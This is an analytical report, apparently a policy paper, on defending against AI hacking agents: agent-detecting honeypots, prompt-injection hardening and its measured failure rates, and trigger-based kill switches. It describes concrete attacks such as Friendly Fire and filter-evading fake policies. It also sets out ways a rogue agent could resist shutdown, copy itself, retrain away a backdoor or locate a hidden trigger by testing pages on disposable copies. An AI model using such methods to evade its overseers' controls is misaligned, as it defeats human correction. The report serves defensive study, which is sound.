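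Over about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and 8 potential AI agents, or about one in a million. The trial predates the first large attacks known to have relied on agents, so the share is probably higher now. The method could also miss agents because it relies on their responding to injected text, and a hardened agent that ignored the text would look like an ordinary script. It could miss more as agents are hardened, so a count that stayed low might mean either that there were few agents or that most had become resistant.

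The connection rule that Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues tested serves a similar purpose without an injection. An attacker can counter it by telling the agent to lie, and agents given that instruction gave the false name in 92% of runs. The researchers could still identify the right model from the style of the texts that the server made agents write, and did so in 77% of runs with the instruction and 81% without it. In a small public trial, their decoys recorded real attacks, including one by an agent whose model and software they had not planned for.

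Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report on detecting offensive cyber agents, argue that detection deserves priority because defenders must notice and understand an attack before they can respond. They expect agents to vary their behaviour so much that any fixed description of an attack will soon be out of date. Policymakers currently have little evidence of how attackers behave, and decoys designed for agents would provide some. They recommend that governments and philanthropists fund research on such honeypots, and that organisations already running ordinary honeypots start collecting data on agents.

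### Does deception escape the dilemma?

Deception would resolve the dilemma if developers could teach agents to ignore outsiders' orders without making them harder to fool. The best evidence on how these two weaknesses are related comes from ordinary research tasks. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues altered what agents' tools returned, without including any commands (*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, April 2026).

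To test resistance to false information, the researchers asked models to check factual claims and replaced some search results with false passages. To test resistance to misdirection, they asked for literature reviews and added fake papers to a real citation database. The fake papers cited one another in circles, so an agent could waste effort following references even if it believed nothing in them. The main experiments covered five older models. The researchers then repeated part of the work on newer models, with half the search results false.

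| Model | Confidently gave a wrong verdict | Entered the circle of fake papers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

The newer models reached wrong verdicts 42.5% of the time on average, down from 58.4% for the older models, but they entered the false trail about as often. The researchers also tested whether the features that predicted success with one kind of deception could predict success with the other. The predictions scored 0.55 and 0.58, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Zhan and colleagues concluded that resisting false information and resisting misdirection are separate abilities, and that improving one does little to improve the other.

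If that finding carries over to attacks, better fact-checking would reduce the effectiveness of a fake password more than that of a maze of folders. But the evidence is suggestive at best. Citation searches are very different from break-ins, and the two newer models that resisted false passages best also entered the false trail least often. With only five models, a connection between the two abilities could easily go unnoticed.

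The same paper reports a small additional test suggesting that hardening agents can also weaken deception. The test used spotlighting, a defence against prompt injection that here meant prompting agents to scrutinise what their tools returned. Spotlighting cut the success rate of false passages from 41% to 14%, and that of false trails from 48.5% to zero. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed from 83% to 54%. An attacker who can run an agent many times might accept that loss, although a company selling an assistant could hardly do so.

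Attackers may be able to teach their agents to spot honeypots without causing many false alarms. In the *Rouxii* experiment, agents given a changed prompt that taught them to recognise honeypots mistook a real service for one only 0.7% of the time. Without that prompt, the agents had come across much the same clues but had not taken them as signs of a trap.

Consistent decoys make such checks harder. Most of ARTEX's doubts in Roh's experiment came from tests that exposed an inconsistency, such as an endpoint that returned the same secret whatever the request. Even so, five of the ten reports that called some item a decoy presented another planted secret as real. *AgentSnare* has fewer inconsistencies to find, and an attacker built to look for honeypots succeeded on none of 15 tasks against it, compared with 3 of 15 without a defence. But that attacker relied on decoy evidence less often,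 in 77.6% of its claims to have finished, against 96.5% for an attacker using the same model without the warning about honeypots.

So deception faces the same dilemma, though it may lose its effect more slowly. Developers have good reason to make agents harder to fool, because a false web page can mislead an honest agent too, and rogue agents that run on the improved models will also be harder to fool. But falsehoods are harder to guard against than orders. An agent can reject an order simply because it came from a stranger's server, but it can't reject all the information there, because it has no other way to learn about its target.

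Checking can also reveal the agent, because often the only way to find out whether a password works is to try it, and trying a fake one sets off the alarm. Better fact-checking would therefore most weaken defences that need to keep an agent fooled for a long time, such as AgentSnare's simulated machine. Defences that need the agent to make only one mistake would be weakened less, unless the agent learned to recognise the decoy before touching it.

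## How agents are hardened against hijacking, and what that does to countermeasures

Defenders also need hardened agents. Companies now use coding agents to look for security flaws in software. In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, published Friendly Fire, an attack that turns such an agent against its user.

Milanov and Khlaaf added a harmful program, disguised as a security checker, to a copy of a public software library. They also put an ordinary-looking note in the library's documentation that recommended running the checker. Then they asked agents to test the library's security. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* explains that the agents read the note, inspected the program, judged it safe and ran it, which let an attacker run commands on the user's machine. The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code with three models and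 on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Milanov and Khlaaf wrote it for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and did not need to change it for the other models.

Both agents ran in a mode where a second AI model approves commands that look safe and refers the rest to the user. This check did not stop the harmful program. Sonnet 5 sometimes detected that the added files were not part of the original library, and Opus 4.8 sometimes detected that the program did not match the source code supplied with it, but both ran it anyway. Milanov and Khlaaf repeated the attack many times but gave no success rate. They stopped once their program was running and did not try to break out of a sandbox.

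The Friendly Fire note worked more like the false lead in Heckel's experiment than an open order, because the agents ran the program to do what the user had asked. The note contained no order to abandon the task because Milanov and Khlaaf expected the agents to flag open orders. A recent case supports their expectation. The maintainer of jqwik, a software testing tool, had hidden an instruction in it for AI agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, although some other agents did not.

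The AI Now Institute believes developers can't fix this weakness in the model itself. It advises organisations not to let an agent read untrusted data if the agent can also run arbitrary code, which would rule out much of what people use coding agents for. Developers have instead tried to make hijacking harder by training the model, filtering what it reads, or changing the software around it.

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, covers all of these methods. It deals with agents deployed for legitimate purposes and treats criminals' use of agents as a separate subject. But the methods also affect messages that defenders plant for criminals' agents to read.

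### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers first decide whose instructions should take priority when two conflict. In this instruction hierarchy, the operator's instructions rank above text that arrives through tools, which should have no authority. Developers then create training examples in which the two conflict, such as a request to summarise an email that contains an order to forward the whole inbox. The training rewards the model for summarising the email and penalises it for forwarding the inbox. After enough examples with varied tasks and orders, the model tends to ignore injected orders it has not seen before.

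A defender's message also reaches an attacking agent through a tool, usually in a file or a server's reply. Training a model to ignore an order to forward the inbox will therefore tend to make it ignore an order to stop breaking into a network, because it can't check who wrote either one. A defender could claim that the message comes from the police or the network's owner, but a thief could claim the same thing, so developers have to train the model to disregard such claims.

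This training has less effect on false leads such as fake passwords, which don't ask the agent to disobey its operator.

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model gets this resistance too, and could train it away but has no reason to.

### Filtering what the agent reads

Developers can also put a classifier between the agent and the outside world. This is usually a smaller model trained on known injections and harmless text. When a tool returns a web page, the classifier estimates how likely the page is to contain an injection. If the estimate is above a chosen threshold, the software can withhold the page or warn the agent. Anthropic uses classifiers of this kind, which it calls probes, in many of its products. Its auto mode adds a second classifier that checks the agent's commands before they run.

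The filter's threshold is a compromise because some injections look like ordinary business messages. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025) got past one filter with a fake company policy requiring staff to delete a tracking file whenever they reschedule a meeting. A filter strict enough to catch that would also block many genuine notices.

MELON, a more elaborate check, runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent issues the same command both times, the command probably came from the returned text, so MELON flags it. Nasr and colleagues defeated this check by also instructing the agent to ignore the injected order if its task was to summarise.

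A defender's payload can set off the same filters as a thief's, because both try to redirect an agent in the middle of a task. Attackers can also tolerate a stricter threshold than most companies, because a company whose assistant kept refusing to read harmless pages would lose customers, while an attacker would lose only some information about the target. When the filter catches a defender's message, the attacker also learns that the server is defended.

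Defenders might use a gap in the check on outgoing commands. The check could catch a payload like the one in Mantis's active mode, which makes the agent open a connection to the defender. But if a payload only makes the agent stop, there is no command to check, so only the filter on incoming text could catch it.

Filters are separate from the model, so an attacker who downloads a model does not automatically get them. But some filters are free to download, and the ones Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning built hardly slowed their agent.

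### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The third method changes how the agent makes decisions. The best-known design is CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads anything from outside.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send meeting minutes to the address in Ana's latest email. An ordinary agent would open the email and then decide what to do next. With CaMeL, a model first writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address and sends the minutes there. A separate model with no access to tools reads the email and picks out the address. Software runs the program one step at a time, records where each piece of data came from, and checks each step against fixed rules, such as a rule that minutes can go only to colleagues. If Ana's email also contains an order to forward the inbox, the order has no effect, because no step in the program forwards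 the inbox.

Training and filters only make a successful injection less likely. The Frontier Model Forum describes CaMeL's guarantees as deterministic, meaning the software enforces its rules every time, whatever the text contains. But an email could still contain a false address, and the program would use it unless a rule prevented that.

An agent built this way would ignore a defender's orders as well as a hijacker's. A fake password could still work, because the program might fetch it and try it. AgentTrap's request for the attacker's API key would probably fail if the attacker had added a rule against sending the key anywhere else.

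But attackers may have little use for designs like CaMeL. An agent breaking into a network doesn't know what it will find, so it can't plan the whole attack in advance. The attacker could have it write a new program after each reply, but then the replies would influence its decisions again, and a defender could put a payload in them. These designs are much better suited to routine work such as handling email. They also have to be built around each agent, so an attacker doesn't get them by downloading a model. If attackers do have little use for them, developers could use them to protect ordinary users without helping attackers much.

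Fixed controls make an agent less flexible. The Frontier Model Forum expects many developers to combine them with filters, because fixed controls alone may make an agent less useful. It also describes a simpler rule, which is that no single agent should have all three of private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. Attackers can follow this rule quite easily by keeping private data away from their own agents, which leaves less for a defender to steal.

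### How often injections still succeed

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates close to zero. Nasr's team thought these results were misleading because the developers had used fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated ones, whereas a real attacker would study the defence and keep trying.

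The team's own attacks did that. In the automated attacks, a program proposed some text, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to improve the text. The team also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

Most of the defences failed. Meta SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected orders, had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but let through 96% of adaptive ones. StruQ, another training method, failed in every case the researchers tried. Attacks got past three of four filters more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. MELON failed 76% of the time, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. On some of the scenarios, the researchers also compared the automated search with human participants, who together succeeded in all of them, while the search succeeded in 69%.

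Many of the attacks on the trained models imitated messages from the system that runs the model. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models often judge who is speaking by how the text sounds. Nasr and colleagues think training works better if developers keep generating new attacks on the model during it, an approach that has had some success in image recognition. CaMeL was not among the 12 defences.

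The defences were mostly research projects, so the results may not apply to current commercial models. Anthropic gave more recent figures in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's tests. Gray Swan ran one of the tests, using 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models. The attacks came from public competitions like the one Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) described. They were designed to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making payments, in 37 scenarios.

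Attacks against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 1.0% with 15 attempts. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest success rate with 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's general safety filters but without its injection probes. It tested other companies' models as offered to the public, with whatever protection that includes.

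These rates go out of date quickly, even for the same model. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time in July and 4.8% in September. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.8% for Fable 5, which had risen to 6.5% by September. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the test in the meantime, so the rise probably reflects better attacks. Newer models are not always harder to hijack. In the July figures that Schneier relayed, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was close to its predecessor's 20.8%.

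The choice of attacker mattered even more in Anthropic's coding tests. These used an automated attacker called Shade. Gray Swan trained it on 40 scenarios and then ran it on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later built a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before answering.

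| Model | Original Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Opus 5 looked well protected against the original attacker and almost defenceless against the stronger one. Yet The Decoder had reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. Both results can be right, because the tests covered different tasks and safeguards. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker unrealistic because real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact task they will attack.

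When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like hacking, one of Anthropic's filters sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of requests in the test with the stronger attacker, and all the successful attacks were on replies from Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That may exaggerate its resistance, since the filter had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking. The filter could also help defenders, because a criminal who used Fable 5.1 to break into a network might often get Opus 4.8 instead, and a planted order would then be more likely to work.

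In other settings, attacks rarely worked. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts. In Anthropic's browser test, with 110 scenarios and ten attempts at each, attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time without safeguards and never with auto mode. Auto mode had failed to stop Friendly Fire, but that attack involved a coding task and older models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. In tests of agents without the usual safeguards, it also refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. That combination is bad for defenders, because the model could be easier for a criminal to use in an attack but no easier for a defender to divert. In November, Anthropic also announced a successor to Fable 5.1 in *Introducing Claude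 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Attackers can't run the Claude models, which had the lowest rates, on their own machines. Gray Swan also tested Qwen 3.8, which comes from a family with open-weight models, but not on tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen. No model from another company did better than 9.2%, so attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Qwen 3.8 at least that often. Injections seldom worked on a Qwen3.8 model in the standard benchmarks in *RAISED*, which may therefore have made it look safer than it was.

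### The case against "anti-agent weapons"

The 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents considers how to stop future AI systems that could run hacking campaigns for weeks or months without human help. It discusses "anti-agent weapons", inputs designed to make an attacking agent malfunction, reveal information or abandon its goal. The report calls them a "speculative moonshot" for advanced defenders and advises against using them as a main defence.

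It argues that the most reliable methods of designing such inputs usually benefit from access to the model's weights (its parameters), which defenders would not have for an unknown agent. Results from Nasr and colleagues make this lack of access seem less important. They found that methods using the weights were still unreliable against language models, and they generally recommended methods that work directly with text.

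Defenders would have more trouble getting enough practice. Without the weights, finding a dependable attack usually takes hundreds or thousands of attempts and feedback on how the model responds. A defender may meet an attacking agent only briefly and learn little about why a payload failed. Shade's high success rates came from training on the same scenarios and making many attempts, which defenders usually couldn't do. In Gray Swan's broader test, even with 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 only 1.0% of the time. If defenders' payloads did no better, a network with 15 different ones would divert such an agent in about one of every hundred attacks.

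Defenders also have to put the payload where the agent will read it. The report compares payloads to landmines, which work only if someone steps on them. The decoys used by Mantis and by Singer and colleagues drew agents in easily, but more capable agents might be more careful, especially if their operators teach them to recognise honeypots.

According to the report, attackers will probably add their own protection to whatever hardening AI companies have done. They could use filters, or have another model paraphrase each text before the agent reads it. Paraphrasing can destroy an attack on the agent that depends on an exact string of characters, but it might leave a plain-language order intact.

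This last argument implies that defenders would lose some of these countermeasures even if AI companies stopped hardening their models. The countermeasures would mainly work against less careful attackers, who might not protect their agents.

The report allows for some exceptions. If an attacking agent runs on an open-weight model and defenders can work out which one, they can practise on their own copy for as long as they like. The method that Pasquini and colleagues used to identify models from their writing would help defenders work this out. But the attacker may have retrained the model or added filters, and the defenders' copy would not include those changes, so a payload that worked every time in testing could still fail.

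Defenders might also have an advantage at chokepoints, places an agent has to pass through to reach its target, such as a particular database. An agent is much more likely to read a payload there than one on an arbitrary server. The report suggests that an organisation like the US National Security Agency would be in the best position to use this, because its networks are divided into separate parts and its skilled staff could prepare payloads in advance. It also mentions attacks that work on many models and exploit weaknesses the attackers can't fix, though Nasr and colleagues did not show that any single text could do this.

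Neither exception helps a small company much. It could use payloads developed by a larger organisation, but sharing them widely would make it easier for attackers to collect them and train filters on them.

### Testing the same payload on newer models

The best way to measure how hardening affects countermeasures would be to try the same defensive payload on successive versions of a model. Heckel's decoy and Mantis were tested only on models available in 2024, so those experiments can't show how quickly a payload loses its effect. Later tests used different agents, payloads and targets, which makes it hard to tell how much of any change came from hardening.

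Anthropic already runs roughly this kind of test with attackers' payloads. For its browser test, it developed attacks against Opus 4.7 and then tried them on newer models without safeguards. They succeeded 6.0% of the time against Fable 5, 2.6% against Fable 5.1, 2.1% against Opus 5 and 0.3% against Sonnet 5. An order to stop could give quite different results, because stopping is not a harmful action that the model has learned to avoid. Researchers could test such an order, a context bomb and a false lead in the same way, with the agent attacking a practice network.

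Friendly Fire gives a small hint of what research on false leads might find. Its attack worked on Sonnet 4.6 and then, unchanged, on Sonnet 5, even though Sonnet 5 was the hardest of the four Claude models to hijack in Anthropic's coding tests without probes. Sonnet 5 could resist most of Shade's injected orders and still run a harmful program that seemed useful for its task. Friendly Fire doesn't give a success rate for each model, so it can't show whether Sonnet 5 was harder to fool than Sonnet 4.6.

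## The proposal of selective robustness, and what it costs

Developers could try to harden agents against everyone except defenders. The idea came up in 2023, in the discussion of *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a post by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The post argued that nearly all AI systems of the time would fail if someone searched hard enough for an input that broke them. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and prompt injections are one kind. Skill at a task gave little protection. KataGo, a superhuman program for the board game Go, lost 97% of its games to an opponent trained to exploit it, even though training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo.

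The post was mostly about helper systems, which developers use to train or check a main system that acts in the world. A check is of little use if the main system can fool the helper doing the checking. The post described weaknesses in the main system as less worrying, and the discussion turned to whether some of them might be worth keeping.

### A suggestion from 2023

One commenter thought jailbreaks might help people expose a rogue AI. For example, an AI that had secretly broken into a server could have trouble hiding the break-in from people who could keep trying jailbreaks. The commenter suggested that developers might ideally make AIs resist most attacks but leave them vulnerable in "a few (ideally secret) edge cases".

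The commenter also saw the main difficulty, which is that the weaknesses would matter most once AIs had begun to retrain themselves without permission, and those AIs might remove the weaknesses. The commenter guessed that solving robustness would do more good than harm.

One of the post's authors agreed that weaknesses in a main system could be useful, but pointed out that criminals and hostile AIs could exploit them too. That risk might be acceptable for a system that researchers keep off all networks while it helps them build a safer successor. The author also imagined a weakness that would be "cryptographically hard to discover" for anyone who didn't know its design.

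Even so, the author expected the benefit to be brief. If robustness is achievable in practice, advanced AIs will eventually make themselves robust. Defenders could use the weakness only while AIs were dangerous enough to need stopping but not yet capable enough to fix it. The weakness might still serve as an early warning.

The value of the proposal therefore depends on when, if ever, robustness arrives. The FAR.AI post gave a 20% chance that it comes before AI transforms society, 45% that it comes afterwards, and 35% that it never comes. If it never comes, defenders won't need to plant weaknesses, because AIs will already have plenty. If it comes late, through AIs that improve themselves, those AIs may remove planted weaknesses along with accidental ones. The proposal helps most if people solve robustness early, since a planted weakness would then be the only one left. Injections still succeed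 against the best of today's models often enough to worry users, but far too rarely for a defender to rely on them.

### Agents that only their owners can stop

A similar idea appeared in 2026 in work on cyberweapons. In *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, the report that advised defenders not to depend on anti-agent weapons, Ee, Rosen and colleagues discuss how a government could keep control of attack agents it had built. They think a ban on such agents is unlikely to succeed soon, because states will want them for espionage and other purposes.

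The operators of such an agent need a last-resort way to stop it if it escapes their control or starts to harm bystanders. But the agent will work inside hostile networks, where skilled people will try to stop it or turn it against its owner. These people might also be able to exploit any access the operators keep for themselves.

Ordinary supervision is not much help, because the operators will probably have little contact with the agent once they release it. Regular messages could expose the agent or reveal who sent it. Writing "shut down when told to" into the agent's standing instructions would not be enough either. Ee and colleagues expect the agent to resist, because avoiding shutdown is part of its work.

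They suggest two kinds of kill switch. One is a backdoor whose trigger only the deployer knows. They compare it to the attack on XZ Utils, an open-source library in which someone hid malicious code that only a particular cryptographic key could activate. The deployer would have to get the trigger to the agent without revealing who sent it, and remove clues about the trigger from the training data so that the agent could not recognise or disable it.

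The other is automatic self-destruction. A second AI system travels with the agent, watches it for signs of tampering or strange behaviour, and has the authority to shut it down. The deployer can make this monitor harder to corrupt by giving it a separate model, fewer tools and no shared memory, but this does not guarantee its safety. Ee and colleagues want the monitor to shut the agent down when in doubt. Some missions would fail, but Ee and colleagues consider it far worse for an enemy to capture the agent or for nobody to control it. They acknowledge that many of their proposed safeguards rely on immature or untested technology.

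The 2023 commenter was thinking of weaknesses that people could use against any dangerous AI, while these kill switches are for the deployer's own agent. That is an easier problem, because the deployer, unlike a criminal, wants the agent to have the switch.

### What counts as selective robustness

Selective robustness means resistance to hijacking by everyone except the holders of an authorised trigger. To tell whether a particular model has it, a tester would need to check three things:

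1. Without the trigger, attackers hijack agents that run on the model no more often than they would if developers had hardened it in the same way and added no trigger.
2. When an agent reads a trigger from an authorised holder, it reliably does what the developers designed it to do in response.
3. Nobody else can produce a working trigger at a cost worth paying, even after studying the model.

A model that stops whenever someone claims to be the police passes the second test but fails the third. An ordinary hardened model passes the first but fails the second. The third test is hardest for an open-weight model to pass, because an attacker can download a copy and experiment on it in private for years.

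The second test begins only when the agent reads the trigger. Getting the trigger to the agent is a separate problem, so a model could pass all three tests in a laboratory and still be impossible to stop in practice. An operator's ordinary off switch doesn't count as selective robustness, because it works on the software around the model and needs no planted weakness.

### Halting an agent and steering it

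A trigger could halt the agent, or it could steer the agent by making it treat the rest of the message as orders from its operator. A defender could do more with a steering trigger, such as getting the agent to report who sent it, undo its changes, or help find other copies of itself. Developers can also train a model to answer a trigger with one exact piece of code, which an agent with the right tools might then run.

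But anyone who obtained a steering trigger could hijack every agent that runs on the model. The hardening would still block attackers without the trigger, but anyone who had it would have a more reliable attack than any injection in use today.

A leaked halting trigger does less damage, but it can still do harm. Criminals could use it to switch off the AI agents that guard a network and then break in. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records might leave them in a mess. A halting trigger lets someone crash an agent on demand, and OpenBSD's developers treat every crash of their operating system as a security problem.

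FAR.AI's post *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* counts the robustness problem as solved when nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Attackers could still divert most of an AI's resources for a while under this definition, as long as the harm isn't permanent and they eventually run out of exploits. A model with a leaked halting trigger might meet that standard if its developer could replace the trigger quickly, but a model with a leaked steering trigger probably would not, because a thief could do permanent harm before anyone noticed.

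The halt also has to last, because an attacker can write a script that restarts the agent whenever it stops. If the trigger is still in the agent's memory, the agent may stop again, but a cautious attacker would clear the memory before restarting it. The trigger would then protect only the places where the defender could keep showing it to the agent.

### When the benefits exceed the costs

Over a year, a trigger is worth having if

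p·q·L > s·D + F

The left side is the average loss the trigger prevents, and the right side is the average loss it causes. The figures below are invented to show how the test works.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of a serious rogue-agent incident in the year | 1% |
| q | Chance that the trigger works in that incident | 50% |
| L | Loss averted if it works | $10 billion |
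| s | Chance that the trigger leaks in the year | To be worked out |
| D | Loss if it leaks | $1 billion |
| F | Cost of false halts in the year | $1 million |

The left side comes to 1% × 50% × $10 billion, or $50 million. Subtracting $1 million for false halts leaves $49 million to cover the expected loss from a leak. A leak would cost $1 billion, so the trigger is worth having only if the chance of a leak is below 4.9% a year. If the trigger can steer agents and a leak would cost $10 billion, the limit drops to 0.49%.

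These limits depend heavily on q, and 50% is a generous estimate. For the trigger to work, the rogue agent must run on a model that has the trigger, the trigger must survive any changes the attacker has made to the model, the agent must read it, and the agent must respond. Suppose the probabilities of these steps, each conditional on the earlier ones succeeding, are 40%, 70%, 60% and 90%. Multiplying them gives a q of only about 15%.

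| Chance that the trigger works (q) | Highest acceptable chance of a leak, halting trigger | Highest acceptable chance of a leak, steering trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.9% | 0.49% |
| 15% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 1% | None | None |

When q is 1%, the trigger's benefit only just offsets the harm from false halts, so the trigger isn't worth having even if it can never leak.

People may disagree about the proposal because they disagree about p, the chance of a serious incident each year. With the original figures for everything else, someone who puts p at 10% could accept a halting trigger with a 49.9% chance of leaking, while someone who puts it at 0.1% could accept only a 0.4% chance. Nobody has a long record of serious incidents from which to estimate p, and past years may be a poor guide to the risk from much more capable agents.

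The test also applies to leaving agents weak against everyone. An agent that anyone can hijack is much like one whose steering trigger has already leaked, so s is 100%. On the invented figures, leaving agents weak would cost $10 billion a year and gain $50 million. The real figures could be very different, but the ratio of cost to gain would have to be about 200 times smaller to reverse the result. That supports the 2023 commenter's guess that robustness is worth having even though it takes a tool away from defenders.

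L is easy to overstate because it should include only the loss that nothing else would have prevented. If a company could have closed the attacker's account an hour later, L should include only that hour's damage. D is easy to understate because it should include every copy of the model that still responds to the trigger. A developer can update a model that customers reach through its own service, but it can't recall an open-weight model from people who have downloaded it. Some of them will keep running the old copy, so the harm from a leak may continue for years.

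### How a trigger could fail

**The trigger leaks.** A holder may lose or sell it. To make the trigger useful in an emergency, the developer might share it with police forces, hosting companies and the owners of important networks, but every extra holder adds to the risk. If each holder independently has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a year, the chance that at least one of 50 holders will leak it is about 4.9%. In the example, that uses up the whole allowance for a halting trigger, and a steering trigger would reach its limit with about five holders.

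Even a careful defender may give the trigger away by using it. The attacker's software probably logs what the agent read before it stopped, and if the trigger is a fixed phrase, the log will contain it. The attacker can then remove the phrase from whatever the agent reads next, or use it against other people's agents. A defender might therefore save the trigger for a catastrophe, but then it would do nothing about ordinary crime, and nobody would know whether it still worked. Triggers that changed with each use would avoid this problem, if developers could train a model to recognise them.

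An attacker might also find the trigger by studying the model. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns against relying on secrecy, because researchers have often broken systems whose inner workings they couldn't see. The warning was about helper systems, but it seems at least as relevant to a model that anyone can download. But Schneier (2022), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Machine-Learning Models*, quotes a mathematical result in which a classifier with a hidden weakness for every input looks the same as a robust one. Some kinds of model can therefore hide a weakness in principle, but language-model agents are a different case.

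**The trigger may stop the wrong agent.** A legitimate agent may encounter the trigger, or something that resembles it, while doing ordinary work. If a leaked trigger appeared in a news story, it could stop agents that were only reading the news.

Even a low rate of false halts can be expensive when agents carry out many tasks. Suppose agents on a popular model carry out a billion tasks a year and each false halt costs $10. The $1 million in the example then covers 100,000 false halts, or one in every 10,000 tasks. If the rate is one in 1,000, the cost rises to $10 million, and the acceptable chance of a leak falls from 4.9% to 4%. If q is also 15% instead of 50%, the acceptable chance falls to about 0.5%.

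Self-destruction has a similar problem, even though it needs no secret from outside. The monitor triggers it when something looks wrong, so an enemy who can make things look wrong can set it off. Ee and colleagues accept frequent shutdowns because they have government cyberweapons in mind. A company whose agents process invoices would not want them shut down whenever the evidence is unclear, particularly if a competitor could cause a shutdown by sending a strange-looking invoice.

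**The agent never reads the trigger.** A rogue agent may miss the trigger for the same reasons it may miss any other payload. A secret trigger is especially fragile. To keep people from guessing it or writing it by accident, developers would want an unusual string of characters, which paraphrasing tends to destroy. An ordinary sentence might survive paraphrasing, but other people could more easily guess it or write it by accident.

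A government trying to stop its own agent also has the problem of staying anonymous. Whoever delivers a working trigger reveals that they knew it, which is strong evidence that they built the agent. Some agents may also work inside a network with no regular outside connection, so the government would have to break into that network to reach them.

Stopping a rogue agent gets harder if it has copied itself. Suppose a defender has a 90% chance of stopping each copy, and the chances are independent. The defender would stop all 20 of 20 copies only about 12% of the time. Stopping 18 might still reduce the damage, but the other two could make new copies and warn them about the trigger.

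**Someone trains it away.** Attackers with an open-weight model can retrain it, and many will do so anyway to remove its safety rules or make it better at hacking. The trigger might not survive. The safety training that Anthropic researchers tested did not remove backdoors, but as Zvi noted in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, someone who discovered the trigger could presumably use it to train the backdoor away. If the trigger leaked, attackers could therefore remove the backdoor from their own agents and use the trigger against honest ones.

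An AI that could retrain itself might do the same. The 2023 commenter worried about this, and it would make the trigger least reliable against the most capable agents. To retrain itself, an agent would need computing power, some skill at training models and access to its own parameters, so the trigger might work early in an escape and fail later.

**The agent finds out about the trigger.** Even if developers remove mentions of the trigger from the training data, as Ee and colleagues suggest, an agent can still read about it later on the web or in notes left by another copy. An agent that knows the exact trigger can write a short program to delete it from every page before the model sees the text.

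Knowing that some trigger exists may be enough for the agent to evade it. The agent could have a disposable copy of itself read each page first and see whether the copy stops. If it does, the agent can avoid the page or search for the trigger by giving each half of the text to a new copy, then repeating the test on the half that stops its copy. About ten rounds would find a single line hidden among 1,000. Each test costs money and slows the agent down, which helps the defender somewhat, but every agent would know from a law or public policy on triggers that such a search was worthwhile.

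### Which rogue agents would still have the trigger

Agents built for attack are often the ones outsiders most need to stop, and they are the least likely to have a working trigger. Criminals who run a model on their own hardware can choose one that never had a trigger, or retrain one to remove it. If they rent access to a developer's model instead, they can't remove the trigger, but the developer can already close their account, so the trigger adds little except a faster way to stop the agent.

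A hijacked agent usually keeps its trigger, but its operator can normally switch the agent off without it. The trigger would help mainly when someone else notices the hijacking first. For example, the agent might start attacking a company's network at night while the operator is asleep. That company would need to hold the trigger or know whom to call.

If an agent acts against its operator while running on the operator's machines, the operator can shut it down without a trigger. If the agent copies itself elsewhere, the trigger could be very valuable, because the operator can no longer switch the agent off but the model may be unchanged. The agent then has a strong reason to remove the trigger, so the trigger could lose that value within days or weeks.

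The trigger could also help if spies steal a closed model. The stolen model would still respond to the trigger, which the spies may not know exists, so the developer could interfere with agents it has no other way to reach. But spies capable of stealing a leading model would probably suspect a backdoor, and they might also steal the trigger if the developer stored it nearby.

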